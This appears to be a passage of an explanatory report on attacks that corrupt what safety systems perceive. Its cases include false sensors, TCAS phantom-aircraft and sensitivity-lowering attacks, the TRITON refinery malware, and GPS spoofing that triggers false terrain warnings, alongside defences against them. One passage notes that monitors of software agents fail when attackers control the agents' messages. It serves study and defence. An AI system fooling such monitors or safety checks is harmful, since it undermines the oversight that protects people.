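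A monitor that considers every plausible state will not miss the danger if its assumptions hold. However, an attacker who can bring the network close to the boundary can still make the monitor switch controllers. The attacker can do this without a false reading. For example, a phone's owner can deliberately create poor reception, which the phone then reports accurately. Authentication would confirm that the report came from that phone, but would not reveal that the poor reception was deliberate.

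### When every sensor may be false

Assuming a limit on the number of false sensors doesn't help if an attacker controls every sensor. The peak error bounds of Stafström and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, cover this case. They assume instead that the attacker stays below the alarm threshold.

In the example, the error limit of 19.37 under attack has two parts. About 5 comes from ordinary disturbances, which the observer can no longer correct because it receives no true readings. The other 14.4 or so comes from false corrections that don't trigger the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces only the second part. The first part alone is about four times the error limit in normal operation, so no threshold was low enough.

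A bound like this could be much larger than any error an attacker could cause, which would make the filter needlessly strict. Stafström and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated systems, using an observer designed to limit the effect of attacks. The calculated bound was never more than 1.44 times the true worst case, and for 90% of the systems it was at most 1.07 times.

To design a filter that relies on such a bound, engineers need to know how large the error could be. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a filter that engineers can design without this number. They tested it in simulations of uncertain state estimates, so it is not yet clear how well it would work against an attacker who chooses the errors.

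### Too many false sensors or a poor model

The guarantees for systems with some false sensors depend on a correct limit on how many are false. Suppose the wall is 10 metres away, but two of the three distance sensors are false and both read 14. A program that allows for only one false sensor will calculate a distance of 14 and discard the only true reading. Nothing in the readings would reveal the mistake. Tan and colleagues also assume that the attacker always attacks the same sensors. If an attacker switched from one sensor to another, the readings from a short period could include false ones from two sensors, even though only one sensor was false at any moment.

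The filter also needs an accurate model of the system to judge which readings are consistent with each other. With a poor model, true readings may seem inconsistent, and the filter may discard the true state. Engineers can make the check more tolerant, but it will then accept more false states, so the filter will have to be more cautious.

The number of false sensors that a system can tolerate may be unreliable if engineers calculate it from an imperfect model. Al-Eryani found that model errors of a fraction of a percent could change this number by a factor of three. The calculation depends only on whether two states produce different readings, not on how different the readings are, so a tiny model error can make two states seem distinguishable when in practice they are not. The same errors changed a measure of how clearly the readings separate the states by only about 1%. Al-Eryani therefore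 recommends that anyone who publishes the tolerable number also state how much separation they required.

### One source behind several sensors

Extra sensors offer much less protection if they depend on the same source. Suppose two of the three distance sensors calculate their readings from one radio beacon. The wall is 10 metres away, but an attacker falsifies the beacon's signal, and the sensors read 14, 14 and 10. Falsifying that one signal has made a majority of the readings false, so a program that allows for one false sensor will choose 14.

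The guarantee still holds if engineers count sources instead of sensors. The system must then stay observable after the removal of any 2*q* sources, along with every sensor that depends on them. The three distance sensors count as only two sources, which is enough to notice a disagreement but not to tell which source is wrong. Three pressure gauges on one pipe would likewise all give the same wrong reading if the pipe were blocked. Aircraft can face this problem when several systems rely on the same false satellite position.

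Shared sources can be hard to see in a list of sensors. Tan and colleagues assume that the simulated vehicle's five sensors are independent, but a real robot might use a single position signal to calculate its coordinates and its distance and direction from a fixed point. A false position signal would then corrupt four of the five readings, leaving only the heading unaffected.

A safety monitor can have the same weakness. Al-Eryani considers monitors that judge whether software agents are trustworthy using only the agents' own messages, which they compare with models of the agents' behavior. If an attacker can control those messages, the monitor has no independent information and cannot tolerate even one false channel. It may still be good at catching faults that no attacker caused.

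### Checking a position against a map

A different kind of sensor can settle a disagreement between two similar ones. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses LiDAR for this, which measures the distance to surrounding objects with laser beams. In the paper's simulation, a delivery drone had two navigation units, and the attacker shifted one unit's position reading by 20 metres. With only those two positions, the drone would have faced the same problem as the vehicle with readings of 10 and 14 metres.

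The drone also had a map of the city. For each of the two positions, a program calculated what the LiDAR should measure from there and compared that with the actual scan. The scan matched the true position and clearly differed from what was expected at the false one, so the program ignored the navigation unit that gave the false position.

An attacker might falsify the LiDAR as well. Zhang and colleagues assume, based on earlier spoofing experiments, that false laser signals can affect only about 8 degrees of the scan. If the scan does not match, the program leaves out one sector at a time and compares the rest. In a second test, the attacker shifted the output of one navigation unit and also added a false obstacle to the scan. The program removed the sector with the obstacle and again identified the correct unit.

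The drone avoided all obstacles in the simulation, while one with an ordinary controller entered the unsafe area. The comparison is weak because the ordinary controller used only the falsified navigation unit. The method's guarantee is also weaker than those for noise-free linear systems, because it gives only a minimum probability of staying safe, which falls as the flight gets longer.

The method needs an accurate map and surroundings with enough distinctive features, since a drone flying beside a long, plain wall would get much the same scan at many positions. Zhang and colleagues left moving obstacles to future work. Equipment that could falsify a wider part of the scan would also undermine the method, because removing one narrow sector would no longer remove all the false points.

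## Have safety systems in aircraft and industrial plants been attacked this way?

Attackers altered the safety controllers of a Saudi refinery in 2017, and in 2025 aircraft approaching Washington received collision warnings about an aircraft that did not exist. Both are imperfect examples of an attack on the perceived boundary. At the refinery, the attackers changed the program that evaluated the readings, not the readings. Near Washington, false radio replies probably came from the ground, but they may have been sent by government equipment that nobody meant to use against the aircraft.

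### What TCAS works out from radio replies

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is the last safeguard against mid-air collisions and is compulsory on almost every airliner. It works independently of air traffic control. It sends out radio queries, and radio units called transponders on nearby aircraft reply. TCAS reads the other aircraft's altitude from the reply, estimates its direction with an antenna, and calculates its distance by timing the reply. The direction estimate can be wrong by up to 27 degrees. TCAS uses the changes in distance and altitude to estimate how soon the two aircraft might meet.

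If the time to a possible collision is short, TCAS gives a *traffic advisory*, which alerts the crew without instructing them to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, it gives a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend". The journalist Jeff Wise's *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?* (2025) gives typical timings of 20 to 48 seconds before a possible collision for a traffic advisory and 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

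TCAS, the airborne collision avoidance system, depends on both crews following its instructions, called resolution advisories. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) cites the collision of a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 near Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 as a fatal case of pilots disregarding TCAS. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, tells pilots never to manoeuvre against a resolution advisory and forbids controllers to modify a manoeuvre that a pilot makes in response to one. A 2002 bulletin from the US Federal Aviation Administration's TCAS Transition Program told operators that TCAS works as designed only if crews respond immediately, and listed reluctance to depart from an air traffic control clearance among the reasons for dangerous delay. A false advisory can therefore make a crew manoeuvre, and the controller is not allowed to countermand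 it even when radar shows no other aircraft nearby.

TCAS cannot check who sent a reply. Its designers were worried about accidents and equipment failures, and its specification requires it to accept any correctly addressed message. It also gets altitude and distance from the same reply, so a forger can falsify both at once. The two distance sensors in the previous section had the same weakness because both depended on one radio beacon.

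The timing of replies gave some protection, because a false reply from far away would normally make the phantom aircraft seem far away too. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues were the first to get round this, in a laboratory, against certified aircraft equipment. Their phantom aircraft triggered resolution advisories, and they calculated that an attacker could do the same from up to 4.2 km away. However, no other device was using the radio channel in the laboratory. Near a real airport, an attacker would need a powerful transmitter and would have to separate the target's signals from everyone else's and know the exact position of a fast-moving aircraft.

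### A phantom aircraft and a lowered setting

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on two weaknesses in TCAS. According to a summary by OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, one lets an attacker create phantom aircraft with false replies. The other lets an attacker who impersonates a ground station lower the system's sensitivity.

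A phantom aircraft is a false input to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft. It causes a false alarm, as a pressure gauge would if it read 11 bar when the tank was at 8 and the cut-off was 10. Lowering TCAS's sensitivity causes missed dangers, like raising the tank's cut-off from 10 bar to 15. TCAS still receives accurate replies from other aircraft, but it reacts to them too late or not at all.

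The sensitivity level runs from 1 to 7 and determines, among other things, how long before a possible collision TCAS reacts. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues give these times from the published standard:

| Sensitivity level | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48 seconds before | 35 seconds before |
| 5 | 40 seconds before | 25 seconds before |
| 3 | 25 seconds before | 15 seconds before |
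| 2 | 20 seconds before | Never |
| 1 | Never | Never |

Suppose another aircraft is 30 seconds away, at an altitude where TCAS should be at sensitivity level 7. At that level, TCAS would already be issuing an instruction to manoeuvre. At level 2, it would give no alert for another ten seconds, and would then alert the crew to the other aircraft without issuing an instruction.

TCAS normally chooses its sensitivity level by altitude, using low levels near airports, where aircraft fly close together and constant alarms would distract their crews. This carries a risk even without an attacker. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. According to Wise, the jet's crew had received a traffic advisory 19 seconds earlier, but TCAS silences further spoken warnings below 900 feet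 so as not to disturb a landing. An attack on the sensitivity setting would similarly silence advisories at altitudes where crews rely on them. It might also go unnoticed for longer than a phantom aircraft, because crews would have no warning to check against the sky.

CISA rated the phantom aircraft weakness 6.1 out of 10 for severity and the lowered sensitivity weakness 8.1. Only the second can be fixed, by installing a newer transponder or moving to ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. OPSGROUP found no sign that anyone had exploited it and thought doing so would take a high level of expertise. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues thought limited expertise would be enough. Their estimate is probably more reliable, because they carried out the attack themselves, though only in the laboratory.

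### Three hours of warnings in Washington

Over three hours on the morning of 1 March 2025, a month after the collision, crews approaching the same airport received warnings about an aircraft that none of them could see. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what happened from air traffic control recordings and the aircraft's public broadcasts. They identified ten affected aircraft. Eight received resolution advisories telling them to descend, and two received only traffic advisories. Three abandoned their landings and went round again.

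One crew was flying at about 1,200 feet when it received a TCAS command to descend. Visibility was at least three miles, yet neither the crews nor the controllers saw another aircraft, and nothing appeared on radar. No real aircraft came too close to another. OPSGROUP reported that every crew had followed the correct procedure, but Giacomo Longo told Wise that one crew had ignored its advisory. He worried that pilots would learn from false warnings to ignore advisories.

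During a resolution advisory, an aircraft automatically broadcasts some details of the supposed threat. Longo, Ratto and colleagues collected 110 of these messages. All but four gave the phantom's altitude as 2,300 feet, and the median distance was 370 metres. Hoag and Sirigu (2025), in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, found the same fixed altitude in data from Aireon, the satellite aircraft-tracking company where they work. This altitude stayed the same whatever the altitude of the approaching aircraft, which ruled out common faults such as TCAS mistaking an aircraft's own signals for another's. Fewer than three resolution advisories occur in that area in a normal month. Hoag and Sirigu thought the source could have been airborne or a transmitter on the ground, but could not tell which from the data.

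### Interference or deliberate injection?

The closest thing to an official explanation is that government equipment for detecting or stopping drones caused the alerts. At a March 2025 hearing, reported in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused them by improperly testing this equipment. He said the Navy had been using the same radio band as TCAS, despite an earlier FAA warning. Chris Rocheleau, the FAA's acting head, confirmed this account.

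In April, U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson wrote to the transport and homeland security secretaries that the FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the false alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. According to their letter, the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the limits agreed with the FAA and had not told the FAA that it was switching it on. They did not mention the Navy as a cause. They counted ten resolution advisories in the first week of March. This could be consistent with the eight on 1 March, because Wise reports another group of false alerts five days later.

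The letter's account is based on an FAA briefing to congressional staff, not on a published analysis. In FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025), the Secret Service said it had not tested any drone system in the Washington area that day. The Navy told Wise that it was not involved. The Secret Service's denial covers tests but might not cover equipment in operational use, and Larsen and Thompson asked whether the equipment was being tested or used operationally. An unnamed official later told Wise that the Secret Service had been testing equipment at the Naval Observatory, where the vice-president lives, without informing anyone. The FAA told Wise that it had found the source and corrected it. Longo, Ratto and colleagues wrote in their February 2026 conference slides that the FAA had still given no official explanation.

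The researchers argue that the data are consistent with someone deliberately injecting a phantom aircraft. They rule out a malfunction because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, showed the same anomaly. A real aircraft less than a mile away would have been visible. A drone might have escaped notice, but it would have had to follow one airliner after another at about 80 metres per second while holding its altitude. The researchers then drew a circle around each aircraft at the distance its TCAS had reported. If the source had been stationary and the distances true, the circles would have met at one point. They did not, so the source was either moving with the aircraft or appeared closer than it was. A transmitter on the ground sending false replies would fit all these observations.

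Longo, Ratto and colleagues also built equipment that could produce this effect. In a shielded enclosure, it made a phantom aircraft appear about 1.9 km closer than the transmitter was. This shows that a ground transmitter could have caused the Washington alerts, but not that anyone caused them on purpose.

The two explanations overlap, since Longo, Ratto and colleagues accept that the source may have been Secret Service equipment. They suggest that a counter-drone system could in principle inject phantom aircraft to keep others out of protected airspace. The explanations differ on whether someone designed the signals to look like an aircraft. The steady altitude and shortened distance seem unlikely to come from random interference. But the security researcher Ryan Gerdes pointed out to Wise that drones do not usually carry TCAS, so a counter-drone system would have little reason to imitate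 an aircraft. The FAA's spectrum analysis might settle the question if the agency published it.

Whether or not the false replies were deliberate, the aircraft's safety judgement failed in the same way. TCAS applied its usual rules to the replies and issued alerts that it would not have issued without them, which interrupted three landings.

### Finding the transmitter

The FAA traced the source by searching the radio spectrum for a fixed transmitter, which takes time and special equipment. Longo, Ratto and colleagues propose a method that uses only the positions and threat details that aircraft already broadcast. A program starts with 1,000 guesses at the transmitter's location. As each message arrives, the program gives more weight to guesses that fit the reported direction and distance, allowing for distances that may be falsely short. It gradually replaces poor guesses with slightly shifted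 copies of better ones until most lie close together.

The 300,000 simulated trials covered three variants of the attack, with two to ten aircraft encounters each. For the variant that best matched the Washington events, the estimates had a median error of 855 metres. The calculation took about seven seconds on average.

The method assumes a single, stationary transmitter. In simulations with a moving one, the median area in which the program placed it grew from about 5 square kilometres to 155. This is useful because investigators can tell from a very large area that an assumption is wrong, instead of confidently searching the wrong place.

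Accuracy may be lower in real use than in the simulations. The researchers made one in ten simulated direction readings completely wrong and called this rate conservative, but about a third of the readings in the Washington data were outliers. A filter removes many of these outliers before the calculation, though fewer good readings then remain.

Applied to Washington, the method put the most likely position about 890 metres from the centre of the restricted airspace around the Naval Observatory, which fits the account of Wise's source. The search area was down to 4.3 square kilometres after two aircraft encounters, within 40 minutes of the first alert, but at a confidence level of only 33%. For 95% confidence, the same formula gives an area about seven and a half times as large, roughly 32 square kilometres. That could still have helped investigators during a three-hour disruption, but it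 is a large part of a city to search.

In the paper by Longo, Ratto and colleagues, the restricted area scored 94% as high as an area of the same size around the program's best estimate. The restricted area therefore fits the data almost as well as any other place. Their slides describe the 94% as the probability that the transmitter was inside the restricted area, but that probability could be much lower. Even a precise location would not reveal who was responsible because, as they point out, a hostile state could put a transmitter near a sensitive site to throw suspicion on the government.

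An attacker could also avoid the method by imitating a newer type of transponder. Aircraft would then broadcast only the phantom's identity, and pilots would have to read its direction and distance from their displays and report them by radio. Longo, Ratto and colleagues recommend a small change to the broadcast standard so that aircraft always send direction and distance, for traffic advisories as well as resolution advisories.

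### Checking a reply before acting on it

Locating a transmitter helps to end an attack, but it does not prevent the first false advisory. Cryptographic authentication would protect against false advisories by letting TCAS reject replies from unknown senders. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues doubt that it could be introduced quickly, because aircraft around the world would need to be changed. Until every aircraft had the new equipment, TCAS would still have to accept unauthenticated replies, so an attacker could pretend to be an older aircraft. Ignoring those replies would remove the phantoms but could also hide real aircraft, which is more dangerous than showing false ones.

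They prefer checks that each aircraft can make by itself. One compares the altitude in a reply with the vertical angle from which the signal arrives. A reply that reports an aircraft overhead should not come from below. In Washington the phantom was above the airliners, so this check might have exposed a transmitter on the ground. Another uses the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when its source approaches or recedes, to measure how quickly the other aircraft is closing in. Both checks add a measurement that does not depend on the contents of the reply, much as the drone in the previous section compared its supposed position with a laser scan.

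These checks would not help against an attack that lowers the sensitivity setting, because every reply in that attack is genuine. The draft standards for ACAS X remove that weakness more simply, because the new system does not use the sensitivity level in its calculations, though its designers did not make the change for security. Other aircraft warnings have similar problems with false inputs. For example, some aircraft have lost ground-proximity warnings because of interference with satellite navigation.

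### The refinery's safety controllers

The industrial counterpart of TCAS is a *safety instrumented system*. Its controllers are separate from those that run the process, and they shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. In 2017, attackers used malware now known as TRITON to reach these controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical company in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public sources.

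The attackers entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a poorly configured firewall. They used stolen administrator credentials to move into the network that ran the plant, and from there reached the safety controllers. On 2 June their software accidentally shut down one controller, which halted the refinery. Engineers from Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, attributed this to a mechanical failure. The refinery restarted after a week, and the attackers kept their access for another two months.

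On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers started a shutdown. There was no physical damage, but the refinery was idle for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue. Each controller runs its program on more than one processor and compares the copies. Investigators found that the controllers had shut down after this check failed. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attack was not fully understood until November, when the security company Dragos published its analysis of the software.

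What the attackers wanted is uncertain. Dragos believes that the way they targeted the six controllers could have led to major damage and deaths, but this is not evidence that they planned such harm. Idaho National Laboratory describes the August shutdown as the result of the attackers activating their software, but a failed validation check looks more like a mistake than a deliberate way to stop the plant. Because the controllers shut the plant down, nobody saw how they would have responded to a real emergency. The harm that did occur came from an unnecessary shutdown, although the greater fear was that the controllers would fail to shut the plant down when it was in danger.

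### Why TRITON is a border case

Suppose the pressure tank had a second controller whose only function was to stop the pump at 10 bar. TRITON resembles an attack that rewrites this second controller's program. The gauge still shows the true pressure, and the first controller runs the pump as before.

For the plant as a whole, this looks like an attack on the perceived boundary, because the part that judges danger becomes unreliable while the part that runs the process can stay the same. But the safety controller also chooses whether to shut down the plant. Considered by itself, it receives true readings and follows a corrupted program, so the attack has changed its policy.

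Restoring correct information does not settle how to classify TRITON either. The readings were never false, so they need no correction. Replacing the altered program would repair the safety system, but a program is not a signal, a setting or a label. If the attackers had changed only a stored limit, say from 10 to 15 bar, they would have moved a threshold, much as lowering the sensitivity does in TCAS, but TRITON went further and altered the safety logic.

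Extra sensors and checks on suspicious readings would not have detected the attack at Petro Rabigh, because they test whether the inputs are true. A plant also needs to control who can change a safety program and check that the running program is the approved one. The redundant processors provided part of this protection by comparing their copies of the program.

Idaho National Laboratory focuses on detecting such an attack earlier. Blocking the attackers at the misconfigured firewall would have kept them from reaching the safety controllers. Once they were past it, alerts for administrator logins might have revealed that they were using stolen credentials, and monitoring network traffic and system files can expose later steps. The analysts identified 41 signs of the attack that preceded the August shutdown, and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them in the 90 days before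 it. They estimate that recognising these signs sooner could have cut the time needed to understand and respond to the attack to less than ten days.

The analysts made that estimate in hindsight, already knowing which events belonged to an attack. Plant staff would have had to distinguish those events from ordinary work, in which engineers also log in remotely and load new programs. The June shutdown was much harder to overlook, and under the laboratory's method, operators are supposed to consider a malicious cause when they investigate such an event. If the engineers had compared the stopped controller's program with a trusted copy in June, they might have discovered the intrusion two months before the second shutdown.

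## What do people do once a safety alarm has become unreliable?

People may obey an unreliable alarm, ignore it or switch it off. Airline crews have done all three since 2023, when false satellite signals began to trigger terrain warnings. A terrain warning is an instruction to "pull up" because the aircraft seems about to hit the ground. The false ones have continued for three years, mostly around the same conflict zones. The false collision warnings near Washington, by contrast, ended too soon to show whether crews would learn to distrust them.

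### How a false altitude produces "pull up"

Airliners have two kinds of ground-proximity warning. The basic kind uses a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly below, and warns the crew if that height is too low or shrinking too fast. The *look-ahead* kind compares the aircraft's position with a database of terrain, obstacles and runways, so it can warn of a mountain ahead.

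False satellite signals severely disrupt the look-ahead warnings but do not affect the basic ones, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials. If satellite navigation fails, the look-ahead system can take its horizontal position from the aircraft's motion sensors, but it relies on satellite signals for altitude.

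Suppose an airliner is flying at 37,000 feet towards mountains 6,000 feet high. If false signals put it at 5,000 feet, the system calculates that it is 1,000 feet below the peaks and orders a climb. The database and the warning rule are both correct, but the altitude is wrong. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, lists missing "pull up" calls as well as false ones among the possible effects of interference.

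The warnings often start after the aircraft has left the area of interference. A satellite receiver can keep false values after the true signals return, and may still look normal to the crew. Crews can tell the flight computer to stop using satellite navigation, but OPSGROUP found that many wrongly believed this also protected the terrain warnings. The receiver still supplies the terrain warning system separately, and crews cannot isolate the receiver.

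Some aircraft take much longer than others to recover from false signals. Slides published by ICAO (2026) describe 397 transatlantic flights that received false signals over the Black Sea. About 74% reported a reliable position again as soon as they left the area, but about 10% still had none when they reached the Atlantic.

### How common the interference is

There are two kinds of interference, jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position and the crew usually notices at once. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits, so the receiver calculates a false position and the crew gets no cockpit alert. Spoofing is the main cause of false terrain warnings, though strong jamming can also produce them.

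Most of the large counts measure lost signals, which mainly reflect jamming. IATA's provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1 signal losses per 1,000 flights, up from 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing.

Boeing's figures come closer to separating the two. *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers' Perspective* (Murphy, 2026) covers 886 Boeing 777s and 787s that recorded their own satellite-navigation faults between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30% of their 305,510 flights had symptoms of interference. Of the affected flights, 72% lost the signal, 19% had errors in position or altitude, and 9% had the wrong date or time. If position errors are a rough sign of spoofing, it affected about 6% of all flights. The 30% is not comparable with IATA's rate, because these were long-haul aircraft and the monitors also counted flights that only received signals from too few satellites.

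The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, told the European Parliament that about 40% of civil flights in Europe pass through affected zones, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA. That figure covers both kinds of interference and does not mean that 40% of flights received false signals.

None of these figures is a count of terrain warnings. The best count is in *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers. The count covers one unnamed air traffic control region beside a conflict zone, where controllers filed 2,653 reports of interference in 2024 and classed 799 of them as spoofing. The reports included 32 ground-proximity warnings. The true numbers are probably much higher, because crews report so little. According to the ICAO slides, pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of detected interference,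 depending on the month.

Aviation bodies attribute most spoofing to armed forces, and OPSGROUP found no case of anyone aiming it at a civilian aircraft. The main targets are probably drones, according to the FAA's *GPS Interference*, the minutes of a 2024 meeting. The false terrain warnings are therefore good evidence of how false signals affect crews, but poor evidence that anyone wants to cause alarms. An attacker who wanted to cause them could choose the moment, for instance a landing in cloud, and might do more harm.

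### Obey, ignore or switch off

Pilots learn to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures. In *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, a presentation for the FAA, Clausnitzer (2024) shows how false warnings make these two principles conflict with good sense. The crew must either ignore a warning or carry out a mandatory emergency manoeuvre that they suspect is pointless. They cannot mute or turn down the spoken warning, which may repeat.

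Some crews still obey the alarm. In April 2024 an aircraft approaching an airport in clear weather climbed to 6,500 feet after a false warning, though the published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000 feet. The crew had no clearance for the climb, and luckily no other aircraft was above them. Two months later, an aircraft at 37,000 feet climbed to 37,400 before descending again, while another approached at 38,000. This cut the vertical gap from the required 1,000 feet to about 600. CANSO calls such climbs the most serious effect that air traffic control has encountered.

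A false terrain warning can also weaken protection against collisions. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, points out that terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts. The collision-avoidance system may therefore stay silent just as the crew starts an unexpected climb. A hard climb at cruising height, where an aircraft has little power in reserve, also risks a stall. In some of the cases OPSGROUP collected, the aircraft quickly slowed to a dangerous speed.

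Other crews carry on despite the warnings. In many reports, the warnings continued from cruising height until landing, and the crew could not silence them. Crews began to doubt terrain warnings and react to them late. Some stopped reporting interference because they had become used to it, and some missed valid warnings about other faults among the false ones.

OPSGROUP calls this the normalisation of risk. A small departure from procedure becomes routine, and the next departure starts from that new routine. Many members of the workgroup feared that this process could undo decades of progress in preventing crashes in which an airworthy aircraft flies into the ground. About 1,400 of the 1,997 crew members and operators' staff who answered its survey rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme, though people who were already worried were probably more likely to answer.

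Regulators share some of this concern. The FAA's current guide for pilots, excerpted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference. But in July 2026 EASA still judged that the problem was not an unsafe condition requiring mandatory action, and its recommendations remain voluntary.

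Nobody seems to have measured how often crews make each choice. The controllers in CANSO's example recorded nine climbs without clearance alongside the 32 warnings. If every climb followed one of those warnings, crews climbed in about 28% of cases. The rate for warnings in general is probably lower, since a controller is more likely to hear of a warning when the aircraft suddenly climbs. No known crash involved a crew ignoring a genuine terrain warning because of earlier false ones. The only evidence for that danger is crews' own accounts of how their habits have changed.

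### The arithmetic of trust

Crews lose trust quickly when false warnings far outnumber real ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real terrain warning occurs on 1 flight in 10,000 and a false one on 1 flight in 100. Only about 1 warning in 100 is then real. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would hear about five false warnings a year and a real one about once in 20 years.

The warning system may still detect mountains as well as it ever did. If false warnings occurred on only 1 flight in 100,000, a million flights would produce 10 false warnings, and about 91% of all warnings would be real. The same arithmetic applies to any alarm for a rare event, including the guard models that screen text for chatbots.

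However, a warning that is real only 1% of the time may still be worth obeying. Obeying every warning is the better rule if ignoring a real one does more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless climb. A crash can kill everyone on board, while most needless climbs only waste some fuel and frighten people. Whether obeying every warning is better therefore depends on how often needless climbs lead to a stall or a collision, and too few cases have been recorded to tell.

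Crews can do better than obeying or ignoring every warning if they can recognize some of the false ones. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 false warnings come at cruising height, far above any mountain on the route. Ignoring those is safe, provided the crew know their true altitude. Suppose also that by quickly checking other instruments, crews identify 90% of the remaining false warnings but wrongly dismiss 2% of the real ones.

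| Response, per million flights | Real warnings ignored | Needless climbs | Share of obeyed warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every warning | 0 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Ignore every warning | 100 | 0 | None obeyed |
| Ignore warnings at cruising height only | 0 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Also check the others before obeying | 2 | 100 | 49% |

The check prevents 900 needless climbs, but it also leads crews to ignore two real warnings. Whether it is worth using depends, again, on how harmful needless climbs and ignored warnings are, and on whether a crew can finish the check in time.

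Pilots who have learned to doubt terrain warnings may keep doubting them on routes with no interference, where most warnings are real. They may also come to doubt the basic warnings, which were never affected. A machine, by contrast, will follow its old rule once it receives true signals again. False signals can therefore change how crews behave even when their procedures stay the same, and a run of false alarms can lead crews to miss a real danger. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier experiments in which people trusted cockpit systems less after a simulated attack.

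### How well pilots recognise false signals

Durieux and colleagues tested whether 30 student pilots could recognise false navigation data without any warning. Seven were beginners, 14 had a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor's rating. Each flew three short scenarios in a moving simulator of a Cessna 172, a small single-engined aircraft. In the first, false distances and headings led towards the wrong airport. In the second, flown in poor visibility, they led towards the wrong one of two parallel runways, and the speed reading was also false. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero after take-off.

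The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond to the false data. All 30 seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. More experienced pilots were more likely to call for help by radio and generally coped better, but pilots at every level tended to look for evidence that supported their first guess. Similarly, Franklin (2026) notes in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA's online community, that airline crews may not know at first whether the fault lies in their own aircraft or affects the whole area.

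The average response time fell from 52.3 seconds for beginners to 42.0 for the most experienced group. Durieux and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their test appears to be mistaken. Their published test statistic, 221.90, is exactly the result of comparing the three average times with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the labels for the experience levels. Experience may well help, but the test does not establish this because it shows only that the times are larger numbers than the labels.

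The researchers acknowledge that the evidence on the pilots' biases is also weak, because one person judged those biases from the pilots' behaviour without a validated measure. The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so an attentive pilot always had one accurate display. The pilots had no air traffic controllers to ask.

The study provides little direct evidence about distrust of alarms, since no alarms sounded. It is more useful as a guide to how long a check might take. Airline crews are better trained than these students and fly in pairs, but a terrain warning requires an immediate climb, and a crew with a mountain ahead cannot take 47 seconds to decide whether to believe it.

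### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to check satellite navigation against another source. EASA advises crews to compare their position with ground-based radio beacons and the satellite time with another clock. Crews who do this before a warning sounds will know in advance whether to trust the warning. The checks add work, often at a busy stage of the flight, and keeping the beacons running costs money.

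Some of the other instruments also depend on satellites. Many motion-sensing navigation systems built since about 2010 use satellite signals to correct their drift. A flight computer with a false position may reject genuine beacons because they seem too far away. Radar can also be affected. CANSO reports that in August 2024, aircraft on one control centre's screens jumped back to earlier positions for about five seconds because three of the centre's five radars took their time from satellites. Engineers switched the radars to other clocks.

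A warning system on the ground could provide a more independent check. IATA recommends that air traffic control use one that compares each aircraft's altitude, measured from air pressure, with the lowest safe altitude in the area. False satellite signals do not affect this measurement. But a controller has to radio the warning to the pilots, which takes time, and the system works only where controllers can track the aircraft.

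Crews can also switch off the look-ahead warnings at cruising height if their airline's procedures allow it, as OPSGROUP suggests. This prevents the false warnings that are easiest to rule out and leaves the basic warnings working. But the crew have no look-ahead protection until they switch it back on, and they may forget to do so during descent, when they are busy and need it most. They would also have to remember to switch it back on if an emergency forced them to descend early over mountains.

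Warnings can still be unreliable after crews switch them back on. In Boeing's data, 12% of flights with position errors had not recovered by landing. Crews on such flights may have to choose between leaving the warnings off and using a system that still relies on a false altitude. OPSGROUP advises crews to plan before the flight what they will do if a warning sounds during the approach, and if it sounds again on a second attempt.

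Better receivers would prevent more of the false warnings. A receiver can look for signs of spoofing, such as a sudden jump in position or time. Authentication would let it check that the navigation data came from a real satellite, and special antennas could weaken unwanted signals. Boeing is also working on updates to make its terrain warning systems more resistant.

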